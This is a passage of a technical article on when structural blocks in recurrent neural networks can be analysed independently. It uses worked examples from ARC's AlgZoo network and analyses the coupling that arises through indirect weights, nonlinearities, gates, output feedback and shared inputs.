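# Whether structural blocks in recurrent networks are functionally independent over time

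## Splitting a recurrent network into blocks, and what independence means

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, a sound recording or a series of measurements, one element at a time. Between elements it keeps a vector called the hidden state, with one number per unit. At every step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input. The network has no other memory, so any effect of an early input on a late output passes through every update in between.

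The units in a recurrent network sometimes form groups, with many or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. Some designers build networks this way, and training sometimes produces the pattern by itself. An analyst would like to study each group as a separate small network, but the weights alone often do not show whether that is valid. Even a weak connection acts again at every step, so groups that behave independently over ten steps may not do so over a thousand.

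### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network follows two equations:

```
h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)
y_t = C h_t
```

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. In the recurrent matrix W, the entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j's previous activity to unit i. The matrix U weights the input. The nonlinearity φ is a fixed function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each unit separately. C is a linear readout, so each output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. Most networks also add a constant bias inside φ, which can be replaced by one extra input fixed at 1.

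Starting from h_0 = 0, the first three steps are:

```
h_1 = φ(U x_1)
h_2 = φ(W h_1 + U x_2)
h_3 = φ(W h_2 + U x_3) = φ(W φ(W φ(U x_1) + U x_2) + U x_3)
```

The first input reaches h_3 after two multiplications by W, and it would reach h_100 after 99. The matrix is the same each time.

### Two blocks and the weights between them

Now divide the hidden units into two blocks, A and B, and write a_t and b_t for their parts of the hidden state. The order in which anyone lists the units makes no difference to the computation, so the units of A can come first. The recurrent matrix then falls into four pieces:

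```
W = | W_AA  W_AB |
    | W_BA  W_BB |
```

The receiving block comes first in the subscript. W_BA carries activity from A to B, and W_AB carries it from B to A. Splitting U by rows in the same way gives one update for each block:

```
a_t = φ(W_AA a_{t−1} + W_AB b_{t−1} + U_A x_t)
b_t = φ(W_BA a_{t−1} + W_BB b_{t−1} + U_B x_t)
```

We can write W = D + E, where D keeps W_AA and W_BB, E keeps the off-block weights W_AB and W_BA, and each has zeros elsewhere.

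Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network of this form. It had two blocks of 100 units, with dense weights inside each block. They could set the number of connections between the blocks anywhere from one to all 10,000 in each direction. Each block received its own image of a handwritten digit.

### Block-diagonal wiring

Suppose that every entry of E is exactly zero. W is then block-diagonal, and the terms that link the two updates disappear:

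```
a_t = φ(W_AA a_{t−1} + U_A x_t)
b_t = φ(W_BB b_{t−1} + U_B x_t)
y_t = C_A a_t + C_B b_t
```

Each of the first two lines is a complete recurrent network. One could run them on separate machines, add the two readouts and recover the original output at every step, for any input of any length. *ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that a block-diagonal recurrent matrix, with any number of blocks, splits the network into smaller recurrent networks whose contributions add up. The argument requires φ to act on each unit separately and each block to be a group of units. If the blocks are in rotated coordinates, the split is generally only approximate unless φ is linear, as Cai and colleagues note.

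Their own design, also called ParaRNN, runs many small recurrent networks side by side and combines their states through one further matrix. Part of its appeal is that it needs fewer recurrent weights. A dense recurrent matrix on 128 units has 16,384 weights, whereas 64 blocks of two units, the default block size Cai and colleagues recommend, have 256 in total. Other designers have used the same block structure for speed. *FlashRNN* (2024) divides the recurrent matrix of a traditional network into "heads" that a graphics processor can handle in parallel, and one of the two memory types in *xLSTM* (2024) mixes memory within a head but not across heads. *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2018) takes this division to its limit by making every unit its own block.

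This separation applies only within a single recurrent layer. When Cai and colleagues stack several layers, each block in the second layer receives the states of all the blocks in the first. IndRNN depends on the same mixing, since its units can combine information only through further layers. Even in a single layer, where the blocks' contributions to y_t simply add, their effects on the network's answer may not. If the answer is whichever entry of y_t is largest, the effect of A's contribution depends on what B has added. Two blocks that never exchange activity may also have learned from one shared error signal, so blocks that are independent when the trained network runs may not have acquired their weights independently.

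### Block-triangular wiring

If W_AB is zero and W_BA is not, A affects B but B does not affect A, and the recurrent matrix is block-triangular. A's update contains nothing from B, so an analyst can study A alone and get exactly the states it has in the full network. They cannot study B alone, because B's update includes a_{t−1}. The best substitute is to record A's activity and supply it to B as a second input. This reproduces B faithfully, but the resulting account of B depends on A.

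Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014), in *A Clockwork RNN*, used this wiring deliberately. They divided the hidden units into modules that update at different rates and let slower modules send activity to faster ones, but not the reverse. In one experiment, which trained networks to generate short stretches of audio with no input, nine modules had periods of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps. The module with period 256 depends only on its own past, so someone analyzing the network one module at a time would have to start there. The module with period 128 depends on its own past and on the period-256 module, and the fastest module receives activity from all eight others.

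Independence therefore has a direction, and a claim that "the blocks are independent" is really two claims, one about W_AB and one about W_BA.

### From wiring to behavior

Few trained networks have off-block weights of exactly zero unless someone set them to zero. Usually E is small or sparse, and then the wiring is a poor guide to how the blocks function. Béna and Goodman trained a network to name one of two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Only one bit has to cross in each direction, so each block could specialize in its own digit. They measured specialization in three ways. On two of the measures, it did not begin to rise until fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained, and on the third it stayed low until about 11%. Above those levels, both blocks handled both digits even though the wiring was visibly modular. These were small networks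 running for five steps, and specialization is a looser notion than independence. Full independence was impossible here because the task requires some communication between the blocks.

Groups of units can also become functionally distinct without forming pronounced structural blocks. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports 20 training runs with an objective that discouraged two groups of units from sharing information. The groups became functionally distinct in every run, but in about half of the runs the recurrent weights showed no pronounced block structure.

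An analyst therefore needs to define independence in terms of behavior, but the literature has no standard definition of this kind. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) reports that even modularity has no universally agreed definition. Different fields emphasize different properties, one of which is autonomy, meaning that modules interact only to a limited extent. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) takes its list of properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Two of them come close to a behavioral definition of independence: damage to one module should not affect the functioning of another, and a module should have restricted access to information outside its own state.

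For the purpose of studying blocks separately, two blocks are functionally independent if each block's state and its contribution to the output stay the same, within a stated tolerance, whatever the other block does. Any influence of one block's state on another's later state, direct or indirect, counts as coupling.

This notion of independence is causal, whereas statistical independence concerns only whether knowing one block's state helps to predict the other's. Two blocks with E = 0 that receive the same input will usually have strongly correlated states, though neither affects the other. Two blocks can also be statistically independent even though one affects the other. For example, if A holds a random bit, B can take a second random bit from the input and store whether the two match. B's state on its own then gives no information about A's bit, but flipping A's bit before the comparison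 always flips B's state.

In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit recurrent models to recordings of brain activity to find groups of hidden variables that evolve separately. For linear dynamics, they could require a block-diagonal matrix. That constraint lacked a theoretical justification for nonlinear dynamics, so they penalized statistical dependence between the groups instead. On synthetic data with two separate groups, their measure of dependence was about 0.13, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary model. This is good evidence that the groups share little information along the trajectories in the test data, but it doesn't show how altering one group would affect the other.

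### Three grades of independence

Exact independence, the strictest grade, means that nothing that happens in one block changes the other, for any input sequence of any length. Under the conditions above, zero off-block weights guarantee it, so an analyst can confirm it from the weight matrix without running the network. Zero weights are not necessary, though. If A's activity varies only in directions that W_BA multiplies to zero, those variations do not affect B, even though W_BA has nonzero entries.

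Approximate independence is the grade that most trained networks could hope to reach. It makes sense only relative to a distribution P of input sequences, a length T and a tolerance ε. Write b̃_t for the state of B on the same input after someone has changed A's activity in a specified way, or has set W_BA to zero. B is approximately independent of A if

```
average over x from P of ‖b_t − b̃_t‖ ≤ ε    for every t ≤ T
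```

and if the same holds, with a tolerance of its own, for B's contribution to the output, C_B b_t. A full claim needs the corresponding statement for A. The choice of an average matters. A mean difference of 0.01 is compatible with a difference of 10 on one sequence in a thousand and none on the rest. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which deals with the related problem of when a simple causal model may stand in for a detailed one, gives both a worst-case distance and an expected distance under a stated distribution, each with a tolerance. For blocks too, the worst case is the safer standard, though testing can rarely establish it, since no sample of inputs contains them all.

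The definition should include the length T because, at each step, W_BB carries forward the old difference between b_t and b̃_t while A adds to it. Whether the difference fades, levels off or grows depends on the weights and the inputs, so a test that stops at step 20 gives no direct evidence about step 2,000.

The second reason is that the distribution of hidden states can change as a sequence goes on. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) tracked the state of a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard deviation of the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Several of the recurrent models examined also predicted text worse beyond their training length. The paper did not study blocks, but its results suggest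 that off-block weights that carry negligible activity over the range of states in a short test may carry more once the states leave that range. A further 500 training steps, in which the model started from the final state of a different sequence, kept the spread of states roughly constant and restored performance on long inputs.

The third grade concerns tasks only. Its usual criterion is double dissociation: disabling A harms one task and spares another, and disabling B does the reverse. Neuroscientists developed this standard for patients with brain damage, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies it to artificial networks. Blocks can meet it and still be strongly coupled, because disabling A may shift B's state considerably without changing the answer to B's task. Exactly independent blocks can also fail it. The blocks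 of a ParaRNN layer do not affect each other's states, but they can all contribute to a single forecast, so removing any of them may spoil the same task.

### What a split saves, and what a false one costs

Analysts want to divide networks partly because even small ones can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as challenging test cases for anyone trying to understand a network completely. The difficulty rises steeply with size. If each of 20 units could only be on or off, the hidden state could take 1,048,576 values, whereas two separate blocks of ten would have 1,024 each, or 2,048 in all. Sun and Guyon add that when different modules store different knowledge, people can trace faults and update one part without disturbing the rest.

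A false split loses these gains, and the failure can be hard to notice. Suppose A keeps a running count, B holds a yes-or-no flag, and a small off-block weight adds a little of the count to B. On short sequences the addition is too small to flip the flag, so a description of B as a simple flag passes every test. On a long sequence the count grows until the flag flips, which the analyst's model of B can't explain. Someone who then retrains or edits A, expecting B to stay the same, changes when B fails.

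## A trained network with a nearly isolated block

One of the AlgZoo networks has a group of neurons that receives almost nothing from the rest of the network. ARC calls the network M_{16,10} because it has 16 hidden neurons and processes ten numbers in sequence. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number. After the tenth number, the readout gives each of the ten positions a score, and the highest-scoring position is the network's answer. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the answer is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

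The network has a single recurrent layer and no biases. Its nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It has 432 parameters: 256 in the recurrent matrix, 16 in the input matrix and 160 in the readout.

ARC could explain smaller networks of the same kind without finding any blocks. In the smallest, with two neurons and two inputs, the neurons are strongly connected to each other. The difference between the two scores is a piecewise linear function of the inputs, and ARC checked the pieces one at a time. From this, ARC predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for M_{16,10} ARC looked instead for neurons whose activity has a simple meaning.

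### The running maximum

ARC first rescaled the neurons. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying all the weights into a neuron by c and dividing all the weights out of it by c leaves the network's answers unchanged. A weight of zero stays zero under rescaling, but a small weight can become large, so calling an off-block weight small means little unless one knows how active the neurons at each end of it usually are.

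After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 have approximately these incoming weights (ARC numbers the neurons from 0):

| Receiving neuron | From neuron 2 | From neuron 4 | From any other neuron | From the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If we treat these values as exact and write n2_t and n4_t for the two activities after step t, the updates are:

```
n2_t = ReLU(n2_{t−1} + n4_{t−1})
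n4_t = ReLU(x_t − n2_{t−1} − n4_{t−1})
```

Let M_t be the largest of 0, x_1, …, x_t, with M_0 = 0. The two activities always add up to M_t, which we can prove by induction. Both start at zero, so the sum is right at the start. Suppose that it is right after step t−1. Then

```
n2_t = ReLU(M_{t−1}) = M_{t−1}
n4_t = ReLU(x_t − M_{t−1}) = max(x_t, M_{t−1}) − M_{t−1} = M_t − M_{t−1}
```

The first line holds because M_{t−1} is never negative, and the second uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Adding the lines gives M_t, which completes the proof. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step ago, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

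With the inputs 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, the idealized pair behaves as follows:

| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The proof involves no neuron outside the pair and works for sequences of any length. Analysts hope to get this kind of result from a block, with two lines of algebra replacing a search through an exponentially growing number of cases. Neither neuron could serve as a block by itself, since each one's next value depends on the other.

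### Adding neurons 6, 7 and 1

Neurons 6 and 7 receive activity from this pair and, approximately, from no other neurons. Neuron 1 in turn receives activity from all four:

| Receiving neuron | From 2 | From 4 | From 6 | From 7 | From any other neuron | From the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

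The formulas for neurons 6 and 7 follow from the same identity, if M counts as zero before the first input:

```
n6_t = ReLU(M_{t−2} − x_t) = max(M_{t−2}, x_t) − x_t
n7_t = ReLU(M_{t−1} − x_t) = M_t − x_t
```

Neuron 7 compares the latest input with the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the input just before the latest one. For neuron 1, we add up the four incoming activities from step t−1:

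```
M_{t−1} + [max(M_{t−3}, x_{t−1}) − x_{t−1}] − [M_{t−1} − x_{t−1}] = max(M_{t−3}, x_{t−1})
```

Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is the maximum of everything up to step t−1 except x_{t−2}. Subtracting x_t and applying the ReLU gives

```
n1_t = max(M_{t−3}, x_{t−1}, x_t) − x_t
```

On the same four inputs, the three neurons take these values:

| Step | Input | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
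|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last row shows why these quantities are useful for the task. Neurons 6 and 7 are equal, so leaving out the third input does not change the maximum. Neuron 1 is lower than neuron 7, so leaving out the second input lowers the maximum, which means the second input is the largest so far. Leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number (or zero, if that number is negative).

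ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network of 22 neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima. It gets 99% of sequences right. M_{16,10} has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of that design.

### Isolated in one direction

We now have three nested groups: neurons 2 and 4, then those two with 6 and 7, then all of these with 1. With the idealized weights, each group receives activity only from its own members and from the input. ARC describes the two smaller groups as "approximately isolated", but the term refers only to incoming weights. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 all receive activity from neurons 2 and 4, and the readout can draw on every neuron. The wiring is close to block-triangular, so a group can be nearly independent of the neurons outside it even when they depend on it.

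Raising neuron 4 from 0.7 to 0.9 at step 2 of the example raises neuron 2 from 1.2 to 1.4 at step 3, and neurons 7 and 1 from 1.5 to 1.7. The pair, neurons 2 and 4, then holds 1.4 as its maximum until a larger input arrives. But changing neuron 6, 7 or 1 at step 2 would not affect the pair at any later step. An analyst therefore has to start with the pair, then analyze neurons 6 and 7, then neuron 1.

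The example also shows that the pair cannot correct an error in its stored value until a larger input arrives. In the real network, the other weights into the pair are only close to zero, so a steady positive leak through them would build up in the stored value.

Under the definition of approximate independence, a full claim about the pair would need a tolerance and a length. ARC's evidence is the weights. Its post does not report how far the activity of neurons 2 and 4 departs from the formulas on real sequences, or how much of any departure comes from the other 14 neurons. Training covered only ten-step sequences, so the loss did not penalize errors that would appear after step ten.

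### Where ARC's analysis stopped

The approach accounts for five of the 16 neurons. Most of the remaining 11 have denser connections, so ARC could not keep adding one or two neurons at a time to a group that receives nothing from outside. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

Approximation error was another obstacle, which ARC did not address. ARC reports that the error becomes more significant for the more complex neurons. Judging from the formulas, this is probably because neuron 1's value depends on an exact cancellation among four other neurons, each of which only approximately follows its own formula, so their errors can add up. Some of the error has nothing to do with coupling between blocks. For example, if both recurrent weights into neuron 2 were 1.02 instead of 1, and everything else were ideal, a maximum that arrived at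 step 1 and was never exceeded would be about 20% too large by step 10.

ARC sets a strict standard for success. It wants an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights, which it compares with the estimate that the same amount of computation would give by running the network on random sequences. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 random sequences are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC posed this as an open challenge for M_{16,10} and said it would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major breakthrough. By this standard, correct formulas for five neurons do not explain the network, because they do not yet yield a good estimate of its accuracy.

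### Two readers' analyses

Two readers took up the problem in the comments under ARC's post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and modeled the total recurrent input to each as

```
a(δ) · (largest number so far) + b(δ) · max(second-largest so far, 0)
```

where δ is the number of steps since the largest number arrived, and each neuron has its own coefficients a and b. The model explained 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% for some subsets.

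ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7 are special cases of this model. Neuron 6, for example, receives the second-largest number if the largest has just arrived, and the largest number otherwise. So two separate analyses agree on these three neurons. The reader's model also extends the pattern to neuron 8, for which ARC gives no formula. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

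The other reader, Martin Keane, examined the whole network. When Keane set every input to zero except the two largest, accuracy rose to 100%, so the eight smaller numbers seem to cause the network's errors. Keane sorted the neurons by their behavior and recurrent weights into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and set aside neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's formula predicts.

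Keane also found that almost all ablations hurt accuracy dramatically, and concluded that the network uses all its neurons, though the comment gives no figures. This finding is compatible with ARC's claim, because removing neurons 2 and 4 should do great damage if other neurons depend on them, however little input the pair receives. But it does mean that the five understood neurons can't explain the network's accuracy without the other 11.

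The network's answer also seems hard to divide into parts. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the steps pass, and the readout converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, depends on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Both patterns lie in largely the same few directions of the hidden state. An analyst could not isolate either one by selecting a group of neurons or a separate set of directions.

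Keane then measured how the state develops after the later of the two large inputs arrives. Once we know which neurons are above zero at each step, we can compute the step without the ReLUs, by multiplying the state by the recurrent matrix with the other neurons' rows set to zero. For each pair of positions, Keane multiplied these matrices together to get a single matrix for all the remaining steps. The spectral radius of this matrix (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest came first.

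Given these figures, a small leak that disturbed the state along the leading eigenvector would shrink somewhat or stay about the same size by the end of a sequence of the first kind, but could almost triple in one of the second kind, as long as it did not switch any neuron on or off. A test of independence that averaged over both kinds would hide this difference. The spectral radius alone does not determine how much a leak matters, since disturbances in other directions can grow for a while even when it is below 1. Many disturbances would also barely affect the answer, because a single direction accounted for 87–93% of the variance in the scores when the second-largest number came first. Keane's formula for the final state includes only the two largest inputs, so all of this describes simplified sequences in which the other eight are zero.

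A commenter in the thread asked Keane to use the argument to estimate accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with code and the spectral analysis but did not give an estimate.

ARC's challenge appears to remain open. ARC's later work has concentrated on networks with random weights, which are easier to handle mathematically. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide feedforward networks. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input, but it relies on the weights being random. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a contest to improve on these methods, also starts from random networks. It describes the trained case as "remarkably hard" and says the existing methods break down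 as networks get deeper. That would be a problem for M_{16,10} too, since ten recurrent steps amount to ten layers that share weights.

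## Ways one block can affect another

ARC called neurons 2 and 4 of M_{16,10} approximately isolated because they receive almost no input from the other neurons. Checking for such input is enough to show that a group of units is isolated if the network has a single layer and no gates, and the analyst supplies its inputs. In other settings, block A can change block B's state even when W_BA, the direct weights from A to B, is zero. The influence can pass through other units, the nonlinearity, gates, or outputs that return as inputs. Shared inputs make influence harder to detect because they make the blocks' states change together even when neither block affects the other.

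### Direct weights

The simplest path is a nonzero entry in W_BA. Suppose each block is a single unit, and B follows

```
b_t = ReLU(0.5 b_{t−1} + 0.1 a_{t−1} + x_t)
```

Raising a_{t−1} by 1 raises b_t by 0.1, as long as the sum inside the ReLU is positive both before and after the change. If the sum is negative both times, b_t stays at zero. With tanh, the effect weakens gradually as the total input moves away from 0. The slope of tanh is 1 when the total input is 0 but only about 0.07 when it is 2, where the unit is near its ceiling. Test inputs that keep B near its ceiling can therefore make a large off-block weight seem unimportant.

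### Paths through other units

Now take three single-unit blocks in a linear network, with these recurrent weights:

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| To B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| To C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weight from A to B is zero. But A affects C at the next step, and C affects B one step later. The strength of this two-step path is the entry for A and B in W², which is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In general, the same entry in W^k is the change in B, k steps later, after someone raises A's activity by 1:

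| Steps later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.075 |

An analyst who compares the blocks one step apart finds nothing, and the effect is largest after three and four steps.

The powers appear because a linear network's state is a sum over past inputs:

```
h_t = U x_t + W U x_{t−1} + W² U x_{t−2} + … + W^{t−1} U x_1
```

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* to track how an input is represented over time. They trained networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In a linear network with two units and a delay of three steps, training produced a recurrent matrix that rotates and shrinks the state at every step, so the representation of each input spirals toward the origin. If an analyst treated the two units as separate blocks,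 the same remembered input would keep moving between them. The weights responsible are easy to see in a network this small, but in a larger one the movement could pass through units that belong to neither block.

In a nonlinear network, powers of W are only a guide to how units affect each other. The effect of a small change over k steps is a product of k matrices, each of which is W with its rows multiplied by the slopes of φ at that step. Suppose we add a fourth unit, D, with a weight of 0.4 from A and a weight of −0.2 to B. The paths from A to B through C and D cancel in W². But if φ is a ReLU and D is off, only the path through C remains, so A affects B.

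A safer check is to draw an arrow for every nonzero weight, whatever its size or sign, and look for a chain of arrows from A to B. If there is none, A cannot affect B through the recurrent weights over any number of steps. If there is one, the shortest has at most n − 1 arrows in a network of n units. One can therefore also do this check by replacing every weight in W with its absolute value and inspecting the powers of the resulting matrix up to n − 1.

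Every indirect path into B ends with a direct weight into B. If all weights into B from the rest of the network are zero, B has no indirect paths into it either, which is why ARC's criterion works for neurons 2 and 4. Checking only the weights between two blocks can miss paths that run through units outside both.

### Rotated blocks and the nonlinearity

Sometimes the blocks are directions in the hidden state instead of groups of units. An analyst can nearly always find new coordinates in which the recurrent matrix is block-diagonal. Cai and colleagues prove that any recurrent matrix of even size and rank at least two is arbitrarily close to one that a change of coordinates makes block-diagonal, with blocks of size two. In a linear network, those blocks would evolve separately. In a nonlinear network, finding such coordinates is almost no evidence of independence, because φ acts on the original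 units rather than on the new coordinates.

The smallest example has two tanh units. Rotate the state by 45°, with z = Qh and

```
Q = (1/√2) |  1  1 |
           | −1  1 |
```

Choose W so that the recurrence is diagonal in these coordinates, with z1 feeding only z1 and z2 feeding only z2. Let a and b (without time subscripts) be the rotated pre-activations, meaning the totals for the two directions before the nonlinearity acts:

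```
a = λ1 z1 + input to direction 1
b = λ2 z2 + input to direction 2
```

No weight links the two directions. To apply tanh, though, we have to return to the original units, whose total inputs are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Rotating the result again gives the next value of z1:

```
z1' = [tanh((a − b)/√2) + tanh((a + b)/√2)] / √2
```

For small u, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

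```
z1' ≈ a − a³/6 − ab²/2
```

The terms in b alone cancel, but the one in ab² does not, so the second direction affects the first. With a = 0.5, the values are:

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order formula | 0.479 | 0.417 | −0.063 |
| Exact value | 0.480 | 0.431 | −0.050 |
| Rotation moved outside tanh | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0 |

In the exact calculation, b lowers z1' by about 10%. The last row uses an approximation that Cai and colleagues use to motivate their design. They move the change of coordinates outside the nonlinearity, which here gives tanh(a), so the result does not depend on b. Their network avoids the problem because its blocks are groups of units from the start.

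If φ is linear, say φ(u) = u, the rotation to the original units and the rotation back cancel, so z1' = a exactly. A nonlinear φ, applied between the two rotations, prevents this. A few changes of coordinates still cancel, such as relabeling the units, flipping their signs when φ is tanh, or rescaling them by positive factors when φ is ReLU. General rotations do not, including the one that gives Schur coordinates, in which the recurrent matrix is triangular or nearly so.

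An analyst who linearizes the network around a resting state of zero would miss this kind of coupling and conclude that the directions are separate, because for small values the slope of z1' with respect to b is about −ab, which is zero if either a or b is zero. The coupling also depends strongly on how active the network is. At a = b = 0.05, the second direction changes the first by only about 0.1%. Two directions could therefore pass a test for independence on short, quiet sequences and fail it on longer ones, if the states grow with length as they did in the Mamba-2 model that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu examined.

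### Gates

Many recurrent networks control their memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed afresh at each step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two, and the older long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three. Leaving out biases, the GRU's equations are

```
g_t = σ(W_g h_{t−1} + U_g x_t)                 (update gate)
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + U_r x_t)                 (reset gate)
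c_t = tanh(W_c (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + U_c x_t)      (candidate)
h_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + g_t ⊙ c_t
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The update gate sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. The old hidden state affects the new one through all three matrices W_g, W_r and W_c, so the weights between blocks must be zero in all three to keep the blocks independent. A standard LSTM has four such matrices.

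One block can change how long another block's memory lasts without writing anything into it. Suppose W_c and W_r are block-diagonal, but one unit in B has the update gate σ(2a − 4), where a is the activity of a unit in A. The unit in B starts at 1 and its candidate stays at 0. If a stays at 0, the gate is 0.018 and about 70% of the stored value remains after 20 steps. If a stays at 1, the gate is 0.119 and only 8% remains.

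A test can miss this path too. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *ParaRNN*, write out how each GRU unit's next state responds to small changes in the old one. The term for the update gate is proportional to the difference between the candidate and the stored value, so changing the gate has no effect at a step where B's candidate equals its stored value. The term for the reset gate is proportional to the activity that the gate controls, so it is zero for any unit in B whose state is zero. A fair test needs inputs that give B a nonzero state and then a candidate that differs from it.

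Some designs prevent one block's state from setting another block's gates within a layer, mainly for speed. Danieli and colleagues made every recurrent matrix in their GRU diagonal, including those for the gates, so each unit in a layer is a separate recurrent network. They did the same in an LSTM, where each of these networks keeps two numbers instead of one. In both designs, later layers mix the units. They trained both as language models with about 7 billion parameters, and both predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024) describes the sLSTM, the memory type in *xLSTM* that mixes within heads, as having block-diagonal recurrent matrices for the gates as well as the cell input, though the weights on the input act across all heads. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, went further and computed the forget gate without using the recurrent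 state.

### Outputs that return as inputs

When a network generates a sequence, its output at one step often becomes its input at the next. This couples the blocks through the readout. If x_t = y_{t−1} = C h_{t−1}, then

```
h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U C h_{t−1}) = φ((W + UC) h_{t−1})
```

When a network's output is fed back as its input, the network behaves as if its recurrent matrix were W + UC, where U contains the input weights and C the output weights. The effective weights from block A to block B are then W_BA + U_B C_A. For example, if W_BA is zero, A contributes to the output with a weight of 0.8, and B receives the input with a weight of 0.5, the effective weight from A to B is 0.4, although no recurrent weight links them.

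Language models return a token instead of a number, which makes the coupling abrupt. Suppose two candidate tokens score 3.0 and 2.9, and the program always picks the higher score. If a change in A raises the second score by 0.05, the program still picks the first token and B is unaffected, but a rise of 0.2 makes it pick the second. B then receives a different next input, and the rest of the text may change too.

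This path is absent when an analyst runs the network on fixed text. The earlier definition of approximate independence also leaves out feedback, because it compares B's states on the same input. Blocks can meet that definition and still affect each other during generation. Researchers who claim independence should therefore say whether the inputs were fixed, and they need a separate test, with outputs fed back as inputs, to support a claim about generation.

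### Shared and correlated inputs

Shared input can imitate all of these paths. Consider two linear blocks with no weights between them:

```
a_t = 0.5 a_{t−1} + x_t
b_t = 0.8 b_{t−1} + x_t
```

If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero, the correlation between the two states settles at about 0.87. But adding 10 to A's state at any step would not change B's states if the inputs stayed the same. The states are correlated because the input is a common cause of both. Separate inputs can also make the states correlated if the inputs themselves are correlated, for example if each block receives its own image and the two images usually show the same digit. A third block that sends activity to both A and B is a common cause inside the network.

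To test whether block A influences block B, the analyst has to change A's state directly, hold the inputs fixed and see whether B changes. Observing which block changes first does not establish influence, because both blocks may be responding to the same inputs. If those inputs change slowly, A's present state can help predict B's next state even when B's present state is known, since the two states together contain more information about recent inputs than either does alone. The statistical penalty that Li and colleagues used also does not distinguish influence from a common cause, and other measures of leakage should be interpreted with caution.

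### Heads in current language models

Several recent language models contain recurrent layers whose heads are exact blocks by design. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four sequence-mixing layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention, which gives each token direct access to earlier ones. As the Qwen Team (2026) explain in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, each head in a recurrent layer keeps a matrix S_t as its state, and the update runs independently across heads:

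```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
```

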